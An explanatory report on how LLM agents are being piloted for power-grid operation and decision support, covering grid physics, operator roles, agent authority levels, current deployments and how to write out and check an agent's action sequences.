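# LLM agents in power-grid operation and decision support: action sequences, intermediate errors and assurance

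## How a control room runs the grid, and what an LLM agent adds

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM agent runs this model in a loop of ordinary software, where the model reads information, calls software tools and decides its next step from the results. Utilities and grid operators have begun to use such agents for work like outage reviews and network studies, and researchers have built prototypes that also choose actions on the grid. The work and the routines and automation around it are much older than the agents.

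FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by staff of the US federal energy regulator, gives two reasons why an electricity grid is hard to run. Storing electricity in bulk is still expensive, so generators must produce most of it at the moment it is used. Alternating current also spreads over every available path between generators and customers, and operators have no valve to direct it. When a line fails, the power it carried shifts immediately to other lines, and the disturbance can spread far before anyone understands it.

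### Who runs what

In North America, the reliability coordinator holds the highest authority. It monitors a wide area and may act to prevent or relieve an emergency, either in real time or when analyzing the next day's operations. Thirteen reliability coordinators cover the eastern grid, two cover the western grid and one covers most of Texas. Below them, by FERC's count, about 174 transmission operators each run a "local" high-voltage network, and about 101 balancing authorities each keep generation equal to demand inside a metered boundary. Distribution operators ("distribution providers" in the American rules) run the wires, mostly below 100 kilovolts, that reach homes and businesses. These roles are divided differently elsewhere. In France, the transmission system operator RTE both runs the high-voltage network and balances generation with demand.

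This division matters for any software that proposes actions, because the right remedy may require equipment that someone else controls. For example, a transmission operator that wants a power plant to produce less usually does not own the plant.

### The operator's cycle

Operators measure, estimate the state of the grid, study what could fail, decide, act, and measure again. NATF, an association of North American transmission companies, describes the energy management system (EMS) as operators' primary tool. The EMS is a suite of programs that covers most of this cycle. NERC, which develops and enforces reliability standards in North America, defines its parts in *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021). Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) gathers readings and sends out commands through remote terminal units, small computers that report breaker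 positions, voltages and flows and pass commands to the equipment.

Raw readings do not yet amount to a picture of the grid: some are missing, some are wrong, and together they rarely agree. The state estimator combines them with a model of the network and calculates the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus, a bus being a point where lines, generators and loads join. The usual method is weighted least squares. The program searches for the state x that minimises

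Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value the network model would give for it in state x, and σᵢ is the measurement's expected error. If the model shows a breaker as closed when it is open, the estimate can be wrong although every meter works.

Real-time contingency analysis starts from that estimate and simulates possible failures one by one. The operator then decides whether to act. *Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2018), a report on a grid simulator for machine learning, describes the choices dispatchers have at RTE. They can switch lines off or on, change generator output, or regroup the connections inside a substation. Regrouping makes up most of their manual interventions. Changing generator output is expensive, and they seldom disconnect a line except for maintenance.

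The programs in this cycle sometimes fail. NERC counted 220 reported EMS events from 2018 to 2020, and in 103 of them a company lost its state estimator or its contingency analysis. The median outage lasted about an hour, and none of the events led to a loss of generation, lines or customer supply. The yearly count fell from 88 to 58, though part of that fall probably reflects a narrower reporting rule that took effect in 2019. Partial failures are harder to detect. ReliabilityFirst (2023), a regional reliability body under NERC, asks companies how they identify stale data, how they tell a data fault from a model fault, and when they can no longer rely on the state estimator. The same questions apply to an agent that reads from the EMS, because an estimate from twenty minutes ago arrives in the same format as a fresh one.

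### Power flow, operating limits and N-1 security

A power flow is the calculation of voltages and line loadings for a given network, generation and demand. At every bus i, the power that generators put in, less the power that loads take out, must equal the power that leaves over the lines:

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Here V is voltage magnitude, θᵢⱼ is the difference in voltage angle between two buses, and G and B describe the network's electrical properties. A similar equation covers reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth without doing work. Voltage depends on reactive power. Because the equations are nonlinear, a solver has to correct an estimate repeatedly, and sometimes it does not converge. A run that has not converged gives no valid answer, even if the program writes numbers to its output file.

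Engineers use the "DC" approximation when they need speed. It ignores losses, sets every voltage close to its nominal value and assumes small angle differences, which reduces the flow on a line to roughly (θᵢ − θⱼ)/xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is the line's reactance. Lerousseau notes that this makes the problem linear and quick to solve. However, a DC study cannot reveal voltage problems, because it doesn't calculate voltages.

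The results are meaningful only when compared with operating limits, which set the largest loading, or the permitted range of voltage or frequency, within which equipment or the system may run. Thermal limits keep lines from overheating and sagging. Voltage limits guard against collapse when voltage is too low and insulation failure when it is too high. Stability limits cap transfers so that a fault does not pull generators out of step with one another. An older NERC definition, which OpenEI's *System Operating Limit* reproduces, ties the limit to "a specified system configuration" and takes the most restrictive of the criteria that apply, so a limit can change when somebody opens a breaker. NERC later proposed a revised wording to NAESB, which writes business standards for the energy industry. The revised wording begins with a list of facility ratings and voltage limits.

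NERC's glossary defines a contingency as the unexpected failure or outage of a system component, such as a generator, line or circuit breaker. Operators study contingencies before they happen. A grid is N-1 secure if it can lose any single element without breaking an operating limit or losing more supply than the rules allow. A grid can be within all its limits and still be insecure. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and each is carrying 70, both are within their limits, but if one trips, the other must carry 140. According to FERC, after a real contingency operators must bring the system back within normal limits as soon as practical and in no more than 30 minutes, and to a state in which it could survive the next failure. In some places, such as where two lines share a tower, they prepare for the loss of both.

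The French grid has about 10,000 lines, so checking the loss of each line takes about 10,000 power flows for one state of the grid, and checking every pair would take about 50 million. Researchers often reduce this computation. Lerousseau's simulator, for example, omits the N-1 test because it takes too much computation, and counts a grid as safe when no line is overloaded. A controller can therefore do well in the simulator without keeping the grid secure against the loss of a line.

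### From milliseconds to months

Protection relays act first, sensing a fault and tripping circuit breakers. Engineers measure the events that follow in cycles, each a sixtieth of a second on the American grid. The inertia of spinning turbines and the governors that regulate their speed respond to a lost generator within a fraction of a second, before any operator can act. Automatic generation control, a program in the EMS, then centrally adjusts the output of many plants. Dispatchers work over minutes, and the 30-minute rule sets their limit after a contingency. Operations planning, which includes deciding when a line may come out of service for maintenance, covers a day to a year ahead, and network planning extends further.

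An LLM generates its output one token at a time and has to wait for the result of each tool call, so a task with several calls can easily take seconds to minutes. This is too slow for protection, so LLMs can only be used for slower work, where staff already have time to read, calculate and discuss.

### The loop, the tools and the memory

Nothing in an LLM's training forces its output to obey the laws of physics. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) described three parallel electrical loads to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked for four totals. It gave the correct active power (900 watts), apparent power (913.2 volt-amperes) and power factor, but put the reactive power at 100 var. Calculated from its figures for active and apparent power, the reactive power should be √(913.2² − 900²), or about 154.7 var. Newer models may well get this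 calculation right. It is harder to fix the problem that a figure generated by the LLM looks the same to the reader as one from a solver.

Most designers of grid agents therefore have other software do the calculations instead of the LLM. In a tool call, the LLM writes a structured request that names a program and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the text the LLM processes next. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) calls a deterministic power-flow solver this way. Rojas and colleagues add a separate check between the solver and the reader, and they caution that even a trusted tool can be wrong. The solver's answer is right only for the network model and data it received.

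They write the agent's loop as a growing record:

τₜ = (x, Thought₁, Action₁, Observation₁, …, Thoughtₜ, Actionₜ, Observationₜ)

where x is the request. Suppose somebody asks whether the grid can survive the loss of a certain line. The agent fetches the current network layout and operating point, removes the line in the model, runs a power flow, and compares voltages and flows with their limits. If it finds a violation it may call an optimiser to look for a remedy. Each step depends on the previous result, and nobody knows at the outset how many steps there will be.

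In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026), who both work at RTE, connect RTE's open-source industrial simulator to LLM agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Their server offers 34 tools, from loading a network to running an N-1 analysis. Most MCP servers treat each call independently, but theirs keeps the modified network in memory under a session number, because each step of a grid study must work on the network as the previous step left it. It also shortens long results, because a full contingency analysis can exceed the amount of text an LLM can take in at once. In preliminary tests on standard networks and on RTE's real-size grids, the agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis. This shows that the connection works, but Picault and Goubet have not yet published success rates,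 so there is little evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes.

Rojas and colleagues distinguish read tools, which only fetch data or perform calculations, from write tools, which change something outside the agent by sending a control command, altering a schedule or submitting a market bid. They want safeguards such as simulation or human approval before an agent uses a write tool.

Memory also comes in two forms. Short-term memory holds the state of the current task, including the network case in use, the steps taken and the latest solver output. When it grows too long, the software may drop or paraphrase items, and the agent continues without the original details. Long-term memory persists between tasks. *Grid-Mind* (2026), an agent with eleven tools for studying new connections to the grid, keeps its study results across sessions and turns past failures into written lessons for later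 runs. These lessons can keep the agent from repeating a mistake, but a faulty lesson from a single run can carry a mistake into every run after it.

### How this differs from older grid automation

In rule-based automation, engineers choose the condition and the response in advance. For example, if frequency falls below a set value, a relay disconnects a set block of customers. Such a rule acts quickly, and engineers can test it exhaustively, but it covers only the situations they thought of.

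In conventional optimisation, engineers define the problem in advance and a solver searches for the answer. For an optimal power flow, they choose a quantity to minimise, commonly generation cost, and require the answer to satisfy the power-flow equations and the operating limits. The solver returns settings that meet those conditions within a tolerance, or reports that it found none. It does not check whether the engineers posed the right problem.

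A reinforcement-learning controller learns its response by trial and error in a simulator. In Lerousseau's account, it learns a policy Π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in grid state s, to maximise the discounted sum of future rewards, Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The rewards reflect how well the grid stays within its security constraints. RTE's records of its dispatchers' actions didn't include the reasons for them, which is partly why the project used rewards instead of training the controller to imitate dispatchers. The designers fix the list of possible actions before training, and the controller takes grid states as input, not text such as operating procedures or a colleague's email.

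An LLM agent usually has no grid-specific training. Rojas and colleagues built theirs by adding instructions and tools to general-purpose models. Such an agent can take a request in ordinary language, find the relevant procedure, set up the calculation, respond to error messages and write up the result. This helps because, in their judgement, preparing data, setting up models, repeating runs and reporting take most of an expert's time on a scenario, while the solver is fast. Their agent for diagnosing contingencies repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut total violations by 52.3 percent, which is enough to help an engineer but well short of enough to replace one.

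An LLM agent is less predictable, because the same request can lead to different steps on different days. No proof covers its choice of steps the way a solver's checks cover the solver's solution. The categories also overlap in practice, since an LLM agent can call an optimiser or a reinforcement-learning controller as one of its tools.

### Action sequences and intermediate errors

Because the agent builds its procedure as it works, evaluating it means checking the procedure as well as the answer. An action sequence is the ordered list of readings, calculations, recommendations and commands an agent uses to carry out a task. In the line-loss example, the sequence starts with fetching the network layout and ends with the sentence the operator reads.

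An intermediate error is a wrong, missing, mistimed or unsupported step before the end of that sequence, whether or not the final result is right. For example, the agent may remove the wrong line from the grid model, skip the check that the solver converged, use a state estimate from before the last switching operation, or carry forward a line loading that no tool returned. Later steps can build on any of these errors, but the final result may still be right. An agent that tests the wrong line when the grid is lightly loaded may still be correct when it reports that the grid is secure.

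## Choosing the agent's job and how much authority it gets

How much harm an intermediate error can do depends largely on what the agent may do next without asking anyone, and its authority level sets that limit. For example, an agent may be handling a request to switch off a transmission line on Thursday for repairs. A read-only agent finds the request, the line's diagram and the record of earlier outages, and shows them to an engineer. An agent that may advise can also warn that a neighbouring line is already scheduled to be off on Thursday and suggest another day, but the engineer makes the decision and does the work. An agent that may draft writes the switching order, which lists the breaker and disconnector operations in the sequence staff must follow, and an engineer corrects and signs it. An agent that executes after approval can send the commands to the breakers, but the software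 holds each one until a dispatcher releases it. An agent that executes alone sends them without anyone's approval.

The level of authority applies to each action rather than to the whole product. The same agent might file a nightly report by itself but only give advice about breakers. The level also depends on the agent's permissions. If its account can open a breaker, it has the authority to execute alone on that breaker, even if its instructions forbid it, because LLMs do not follow instructions reliably.

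### Outage review at the California ISO

The LLM agents most likely to be in daily use at a grid operator review outage requests at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO). Owners of lines and power plants file a request before they take equipment out of service, and CAISO's staff check it against past records, operating procedures and simulations. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who both work at CAISO, compare this work to airport security because staff must verify every entry and a single error can have serious consequences. Market runs and reliability studies use the information in each request, so an undetected error can distort them.

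In 2025 CAISO began a pilot of OATI Genie, a set of agents from the software vendor Open Access Technology International (OATI). According to Latitude Media, OATI met more than 200 CAISO staff to trace how they worked, trained its models on past outages, procedures and CAISO's glossary, and wrote synthetic test cases. That July, operators were testing four agents one at a time. One picks keywords out of free-text notes and flags possible discrepancies. Others look for similar past outages or assemble nightly summaries. Testing the agents separately makes it easier to find the source of a mistake, but it cannot show what happens when one agent passes a wrong result to the next. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote that the agents' suggestions would remain advisory and that operators would make the final decisions.

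CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer (2025), still called the project a pilot at the end of 2025 in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*. In February 2026, DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), the notice for a conference session that OATI sponsored, advertised an account of "deployment in an operation environment". The claim of full production use comes from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro (2026), a senior vice president at OATI, who was reporting what Gopinathan had presented on a panel that OATI convened. The figures are therefore CAISO's, but OATI, its vendor, published them. CAISO's own two articles describe only the pilot.

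By this account, CAISO's reliability coordinator, which covers much of the western United States, handles more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing the requests takes analysts across several teams about 40 hours in total each day. Each night, before the reviewers start work, the agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. They check each request's modelling and market effect, compare it with past outages and search it for keywords. Finding a procedure or a single-line diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep final authority.

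Eight minutes for 500 requests is about a second each, so the system probably handles many at once or leaves much of the checking to ordinary code. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory (INL) report, describes the pilot version as a mix of generative AI, other machine learning and rule-based logic.

The eight minutes are computing time, and people still have to read the results, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 40 hours. Khuhro does not give the number of analyst hours saved, the share of flags that are wrong or the number of bad requests the agents miss. The misses matter most because a reviewer who starts from a list of flagged requests will probably spend less time on the rest, and so can overlook a conflict the agents missed despite having full authority to stop it. When the audience in Montreal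 asked about such misses, the panel recommended comparing the AI's output with classical methods, separately for each use and each balancing authority. This is good advice, but Khuhro reports no results from such a comparison.

Khuhro also lists "autonomous agents" among the components. They are autonomous in that an event, or the software that coordinates the agents, can start them without a request from a person. He describes no agent that controls equipment, so the system only reads data and advises.

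### Pilots, demonstrations and research awards

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), proposed a broader control-room assistant two years before CAISO's production use. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that would analyse procedures, suggest actions, test them in a digital twin (a detailed simulation of the real grid) and recommend the best one. A human operator would make the decision, because the system is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

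The case study was much more modest than the design. It used Mistral 7B, a small LLM, to match equipment names between the EMS and the planning department, which often use different names for the same equipment. In a simulated grid event, the converted model's frequency and its flow on a major path were close to those from the EMS case. This is useful clerical work, but weak evidence that an LLM can recommend the right action in an emergency.

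*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, June 2026) presents SEA-IT, an alarm dashboard that runs its model on local computers. It also lists reasons why control rooms hold back from using LLMs. The grid follows physical laws while an LLM's output is probabilistic, extreme events may be absent from the training data, and confidentiality agreements keep operational data out of the training data. The paper does not report that any utility was using the dashboard.

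The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, offers a free online demonstration of its alarm assistant, aLLarMa. A user can ask in plain English for voltage alarms, or for "chattering" alarms that switch on and off repeatedly, and receives a table, a graph of the connected equipment and an explanation. A 2026 update added basic suggested actions, so the tool now gives advice as well as retrieving information. EPRI (2026) keeps the operational data separate from the LLM and claims that built-in guardrails eliminate hallucinations, meaning output that the LLM has made up. Its presentation includes no test results to support this claim. Even with perfect data, the LLM could misinterpret the question and retrieve the wrong alarms.

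EPRI's other assistant, Raphson, works at the draft level. An engineer states an objective, and the agent writes a scope of work for the engineer to approve. The agent then sets up batches of simulations, fixes basic problems in the simulation model and writes a report, which the engineer reviews. A planned agent for protection studies would be able to "update settings". It would still be drafting if these are relay settings in a study file, but it would have far more authority if they are the settings in the relay itself. A utility should find out which is meant before it buys such a tool.

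Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has begun work with Amazon Web Services on tools for wildfires, hurricanes and attacks on the grid. According to the laboratory's announcement, republished by AZoM, the tests will take place in PNNL's own operations centre, so no live grid depends on them. On the Montreal panel, PNNL's Alex Anderson described a related design in which agents look for overloads and voltage violations, identify transfer paths, check reactive power limits and rerun the contingency analysis with the recommended action in place. Anderson also warned that LLMs invent data classes and sometimes ignore instructions, for example by writing a query in the wrong language.

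The US Department of Energy announced 278 projects under its Genesis Mission in July 2026, including several on grid operations. POWER, a trade magazine, reports that nearly all are Phase I awards, which pay for finding out whether an approach works. The project closest to the control room is led by Siemens Energy, with Orlando's utility among the partners. Its software will propose switching options that relieve congestion and rank them by risk, technical constraints and operators' preferences. An operator will review each recommendation before any action, so the software will only advise, although the project's title includes the phrase "autonomous topology control". POWER does not say that the project uses an LLM. EPRI won a separate award for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for distribution networks.

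Several other announcements concern planning, where staff usually have months to catch a mistake. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM, which runs the largest US grid, is working with Google and its sister project Tapestry on connecting new generators. Southwest Power Pool and Hitachi hope to cut the analysis time for similar connection studies by 80 percent. Stewart and colleagues report that those studies now take 18 to 27 months and that applicants will still be able to choose the conventional route, which gives engineers a baseline for comparison.

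ThinkLabs AI (2026) claims that, in a test on part of Southern California Edison's network, its software recommended solutions and wrote an engineering report in under 90 seconds. The utility's engineers spend an average of six hours on each customer project. However, the software's models were trained on power-flow scenarios, and the company does not describe them as LLMs.

In Europe, RTE's prototype gives LLM agents access to an industrial simulator but not to the live grid. The examples are mostly American and do not show what State Grid, China Southern Power Grid or most European operators use in their control rooms.

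| System | Stage | Authority described |
|---|---|---|
| CAISO outage review | Production, according to Khuhro | Read and advise |
| aLLarMa | Public demonstration | Read, with basic advice |
| Raphson | Research and trials | Draft |
| eGridGPT and SEA-IT | Research demonstration | Advise |
| PNNL with Amazon Web Services | Laboratory work | Advise |
| Siemens Energy topology control | Phase I research | Advise |

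None of these sources shows an LLM agent issuing live switching or dispatch commands unattended, though other kinds of AI may already do so. Stewart and colleagues cite a system at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart-meter data and has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems. They do not describe it as an LLM. They also credit it with predicting which transformers are about to fail, so the figure is poor evidence of how well the automatic switching works on its own.

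### Consequence, time and reversibility

INL's assessment rates AI applications by the damage a failure could do. For each application, Stewart and colleagues consider ten kinds of attack on the AI, such as false sensor readings or poisoned training data, and judge the results against nine criteria. These include the size and length of an outage, danger to people, damage to equipment, cost, and whether staff can still reason about the system. Predictive maintenance is rated green, the lowest consequence. Validation of grid models is yellow, and fault location is orange. Autonomous grid control, in which software adjusts protection settings and reacts to disturbances in real time, is red.

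They also rate the consequences of doing without AI. These are high for fault detection, because outages may grow and repairs take longer when crews find faults late. They are moderate for outage management and autonomous control, and low for predictive maintenance. Together, the two sets of ratings make a reasonable case for using AI in fault location despite the risk, but a weak case for autonomous control, where failures are worst and the consequences of doing without AI are only moderate.

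The ratings are expert judgements, and Stewart and colleagues warn that an application they rate moderate could be high in another company's system. They also built the ranking around deliberate attacks. An agent that removes the wrong line from a study by mistake may cause the same harm, but the assessment does not estimate how often such mistakes happen. Their advice on outage messages is inconsistent. They recommend letting AI text customers about outages without human review, but earlier they call automating these messages a risk, because false information can cause panic and hinder restoration. A utility should therefore use the method but do its own rating.

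An agent's authority should depend on the consequences of its actions and on whether the grid can wait long enough for the agent to propose an action and a competent reviewer to check it. Suppose an agent takes three minutes to propose a remedy after a line trips. If the system must return to its limits within 30 minutes, an operator usually has time to run a separate power flow and reject the proposal. If only seconds remain, the operator can do little more than click "approve", which adds almost no protection. Engineers should then use conventional automation that they have tested in advance.

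Reversibility is easy to misjudge because many commands can be reversed without undoing their effects. An operator can reclose a breaker in seconds but cannot undo a cascade that opening it started, or the death of a worker on a line that someone energised by mistake. INL's criteria partly cover this by considering whether equipment can return to service quickly or needs replacing. A better test for every action is whether someone could notice a mistake and correct it before it does harm.

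In outage review, a wrong record can spread into other studies, but staff have hours to correct it, so an agent can reasonably advise and draft. An agent can also draft a switching order, because there is time to review it and a mistake on paper is easy to fix. It should stop there, because the same mistake in the field can kill someone. A small change in a generator's output, within a range that a solver has already checked, has limited consequences and operators can usually reverse it within minutes, so it is a sensible first candidate for execution after approval. Emergency disconnection of customers has serious consequences, leaves little time for review and is hard to reverse, so it should stay with conventional protection and trained operators.

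Stewart and colleagues similarly argue that an AI that controls a transmission breaker should work under human supervision. They suggest first running a new system in "shadow mode" for some months, with no effect on the grid, so that staff can compare its suggestions with their own decisions. Operators would then approve each action, and the software could carry out specific functions without approval only after clear success. A manual override would stay in place throughout.

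One cited example of clear success is recommendations that proved correct 99 percent of the time. At that rate, CAISO's 500 nightly requests would still produce about five wrong recommendations a night, and a misspelt name would count the same as a missed overload. A utility should count the dangerous errors separately and set a much stricter limit for them.

### How far should autonomy go?

LLM agents are too slow to respond to the fastest changes in demand, so the need for speed, which supporters of more autonomy often cite, is a reason to use relays and other fast controls. Todd Hay, an engineer at PNNL, rightly argues in AZoM's report that people cannot keep up with data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. He wants tools that sort the data so that a person can make an informed decision.

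The argument from workload is stronger. Choi and colleagues counted 1,926 pages in NERC's standards, not counting regional rules and company procedures. They also report that energy emergency alerts at the most serious level rose from 6 in 2017 to 25 in 2023. Vikas Singhvi of EPRI told the Montreal panel that operators now face more data and scenarios, often with less experience of novel conditions. POWER quotes Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory as saying that the grid can have billions of plausible futures, while operators study only a handful.

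These are good reasons to let software read, search and prepare studies, but weaker reasons to let it act alone, because once an agent has found the documents and run the calculations, removing an engineer's approval saves only the time spent checking the result. As a remedy, Hamann proposes a model trained on voltages, power and frequency, which would let operators study many more cases without giving an LLM any new authority.

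Lost experience is also an argument both for and against relying on agents. An agent can show a new operator an old procedure within seconds. But the more an agent does alone, the less practice its supervisors get. Stewart and colleagues warn that people lose skills when software does their tasks, and may then be unable to recognise a dangerous action or take over when the software fails.

Opponents can also point out that conventional software, such as optimal power flow, contingency analysis and automatic generation control, already does the numerical work. An LLM agent mainly adds the ability to work with text and connect these programs, and it can do both without permission to operate equipment. If a task is so routine that an agent could safely perform it alone, engineers can often write it as a rule or an optimisation problem and test that more thoroughly than they could test the agent.

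An LLM agent's flexibility would be most useful in situations nobody foresaw, where rules fail, but its reliability is also hardest to establish there. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that an AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or another emergency that its training data hardly covers, and that operators might be unable to understand why. Without a record of LLM agents handling such events, even in shadow mode, the possible benefit does not justify letting one act alone.

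An agent may also lead operators to take actions that their neighbours don't understand, a risk that tests at a single company would miss. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that its overall performance began to decline as a growing share of operators received AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, which those without it struggled to understand and respond to. RAND does not say that the simulated AI was an LLM, so the size of the effect may not carry over to LLM agents. But the same problem can arise when an agent only gives advice, because an operator who follows good but unusual advice can surprise a neighbour just as much. A utility that introduces such an agent, even as an adviser, should therefore agree with neighbouring operators on which unfamiliar actions need a phone call first.

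## Writing out the agent's actions step by step

After a utility has chosen the agent's job and authority level, someone has to list the agent's actions in order so that staff can examine each one. *PowerDAG* (Badmus and Pandey, 2026) gives a small example from a distribution feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to customers. An engineer asks for the voltages on the feeder at Stowe, Vermont, at nine in the morning on 21 March 2025. The agent makes nine tool calls to produce a chart of them. It loads customer demand for that time, then solar output, then the network. It then creates a model, adds the constraints, adds the objective, solves the model, copies the solved voltages back into the network and plots them.

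An agent can skip a call without triggering an error message. Badmus and Pandey warn that if an agent skips a network update and goes straight to the solver, the solver reports success even though it has solved the wrong network.

### What to record for each step

Each step needs an entry for its input and its age, the tool call, whether the call reads or changes something, whether anyone can undo it, the time allowed, and what must be true before the step starts.

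The read-or-change entry is easy to get wrong. Badmus and Pandey compare the software's state before and after a call, and label the tool "write" if anything lasting has changed. By this test, a solver that stores its results is a write tool, although it never touches the real grid. The entry should therefore also record whether the call changes a study copy, a shared record or the live grid.

Their agent, PowerDAG, has 112 rules about what must come first, which cover 94 of its 108 tools. For a tool n, the rule lists the write tools that must already have run, and software outside the LLM allows the call only if

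N_req(n) ⊆ N_exec

where N_req(n) is that list and N_exec is the set of tools the agent has run so far. Otherwise it blocks the call and tells the agent which tool is missing. As published, the rule records that a tool has run, but not when or on which case. If the agent solves a power flow, changes a load and then reads the voltages, the solver is still in the set, although its result is out of date. A better entry would be "solved since the last change to this case".

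There is good evidence that written sequences help. Experts wrote out 200 of them, from 2 to 21 calls long, for studies on models of four real Vermont feeders. Badmus and Pandey kept 50 as examples for the agent and tested it on the other 150. With GPT-5.5, the agent passed 77.3 percent of the tests with neither examples nor rules, 92.7 percent with the examples, 96.0 percent with the rules and 98.0 percent with both. Gemma-4 31B, a smaller model that a utility can run on its own computers, rose from 47.3 to 89.3 percent. The smallest model reached only 12.7 percent with both.

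A run passed if it included all the expert's calls, with compatible inputs, in a valid order and without unwanted changes. The score does not cover the wording of the final answer. Each system tried each question only once. The test questions came from the same ten kinds of study as the examples, so the systems would probably do worse on an unfamiliar job. About half of GPT-5.5's runs passed with a sequence that differed from the expert's, because the test allows extra readings. A utility should therefore write down which steps must happen and in what order, without requiring an exact script.

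### Connecting the steps to tools

The Model Context Protocol connects RTE's simulator to LLM agents. A tool server publishes each tool's name, purpose and inputs, and the agent's software sends the LLM's requests to that server in a standard form. A utility can then connect an existing program once instead of rebuilding it for each new agent.

Picault and Goubet organised the tools of their RTE server around engineers' tasks. Sixteen inspect or modify the network, four handle load flow, two handle N-1 analysis and six calculate how sensitive flows are to a change. Another exports the study as an ordinary Python script, which an engineer can rerun without the LLM. Picault and Goubet also want the list of tools to depend on the user's role, so that operations staff would not see those that planners use to alter the network's structure. *X-GridAgent* (Wen and Chen, 2025) instead uses eight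 servers, each for one kind of work, such as power flow, short circuits or edits to the grid model.

The protocol standardises the connection but not the order of the work, so an agent can still call the right tools in the wrong sequence. PowerDAG addresses this with rules that sit outside the tools, since a utility often cannot change the code of a vendor's server.

### Reviewing an outage request

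Procedures differ between utilities, so the tables below show typical steps. The ages and times are examples that each operator must replace with its own. An asterisk marks steps where LLM judgement replaces a fixed procedure. In the first sequence, the owner of a line wants to take it out of service on Thursday.

| Step | Input and its age | Tool call | Effect, and how to undo it | Time allowed | What must be true first |
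|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the request | Current revision | Outage database | Reads | Seconds | The request gives a start, an end and a recall time |
| 2. Identify the equipment* | Free-text notes; diagram valid on Thursday | Equipment search | Reads | 1 minute | The network model is the current version |
| 3. Find overlapping outages | Schedule under 10 minutes old, including neighbours' outages | Outage database | Reads | Seconds | Step 2 found exactly one match |
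| 4. Build Thursday's case | Latest demand and generation forecasts | Case builder | Changes a study copy; delete it | 2 minutes | Step 3 covered the whole outage period |
| 5. Test the case | Case from step 4 | Power flow, then N-1 analysis | Changes stored results; rerun | 10 minutes | The case includes every overlapping outage |
| 6. Find similar outages and procedures* | Past records; procedures in force | Document search | Reads | 1 minute | Step 2 found exactly one match |
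| 7. Draft a recommendation* | Results of steps 3 to 6 | Text editor | Changes a draft; edit it | 1 minute | Every figure comes from a tool result |
| 8. File the decision | The request, read again | Outage database | Changes a shared record; revise it and warn its users | Filing deadline | An engineer has decided, and the request is the same as in step 1 |

The recall time is how long the crew would need to put the line back into service. Step 2 deserves the most care, because if the notes say "north line" and two lines fit, an agent that guesses wrong will study the wrong outage, even if the study is otherwise sound.

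Once step 2 has found the line's identifier, step 4 should use a few lines of code to switch the line off in the grid model, which avoids the risk of an LLM making the wrong edit. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Request, Multiple Experts*, trained a small language model on 1,680 examples to edit grid models on request. It made the right edit 88 percent of the time, and 98 percent when a larger LLM first put the request into a standard form. Even without the larger LLM, all its outputs were valid grid files, so a wrong one would load like any other.

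The small model is part of a larger agent for distribution networks. A planner LLM splits a request into subtasks, translator LLMs turn each subtask into a command, conventional programs run the commands, and a summarizer LLM writes the answer. To find the peak voltage in a district on a given day, for example, the agent fetches the network model and the day's data, runs a power flow and picks out the highest value. Yang and colleagues tested 40 requests three times each on simulated networks of 33, 69 and 141 buses. The agent answered correctly in 95.8 percent of runs, which means about five wrong answers in 120.

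### Running a contingency study

Here an operator asks which single failures the grid could not survive at present.

| Step | Input and its age | Tool call | Effect, and how to undo it | Time allowed | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the grid state | State estimate under 5 minutes old | EMS export | Reads | Seconds | The estimator has converged |
| 2. Fetch limits and contingencies | Ratings for today's conditions | Limits database | Reads | Seconds | Equipment names match those in the model |
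| 3. Solve the intact grid | Copy of step 1 | Power flow | Changes a study copy; reload it | 30 seconds | Breaker positions in the copy match step 1 |
| 4. Remove each element in turn | A fresh copy of the solved grid each time | N-1 analysis | Changes the copy; discard it | 5 minutes | Step 3 converged, and generation equals demand plus losses |
| 5. List violations and failed runs | All results of step 4 | Results query | Reads | Seconds | Every contingency has a result |
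| 6. Rank the dangerous failures* | Complete list from step 5 | Text editor | Changes a draft; edit it | 1 minute | No failed run counts as safe |
| 7. Report the result | Grid state, read again | EMS export, operator display | Changes the display; correct it | 1 minute | No breaker has moved since step 1 |

Completeness in step 6 needs a separate check. RTE's server, for example, returns long results in pages, so an agent that reads only the first page could miss the worst violation.

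Wen and Chen show how their agent, X-GridAgent, plans a smaller version of this study on the IEEE 118-bus network, a standard test case. The request is to find the three most heavily loaded lines and test the loss of each. A planning layer divides it into a power flow, a search for the three lines and a contingency analysis. A coordination layer passes results between tasks, and an action layer picks the tools. The calculations run in pandapower, an open-source grid program, but the LLM judges whether each task is complete and writes the summary that the next task receives. If the summary contains a wrong line number, the contingency analysis tests the wrong line. Testing only the most heavily loaded lines can also miss more damaging outages, since losing a large line at half its rating can do more damage than losing a small one near its rating.

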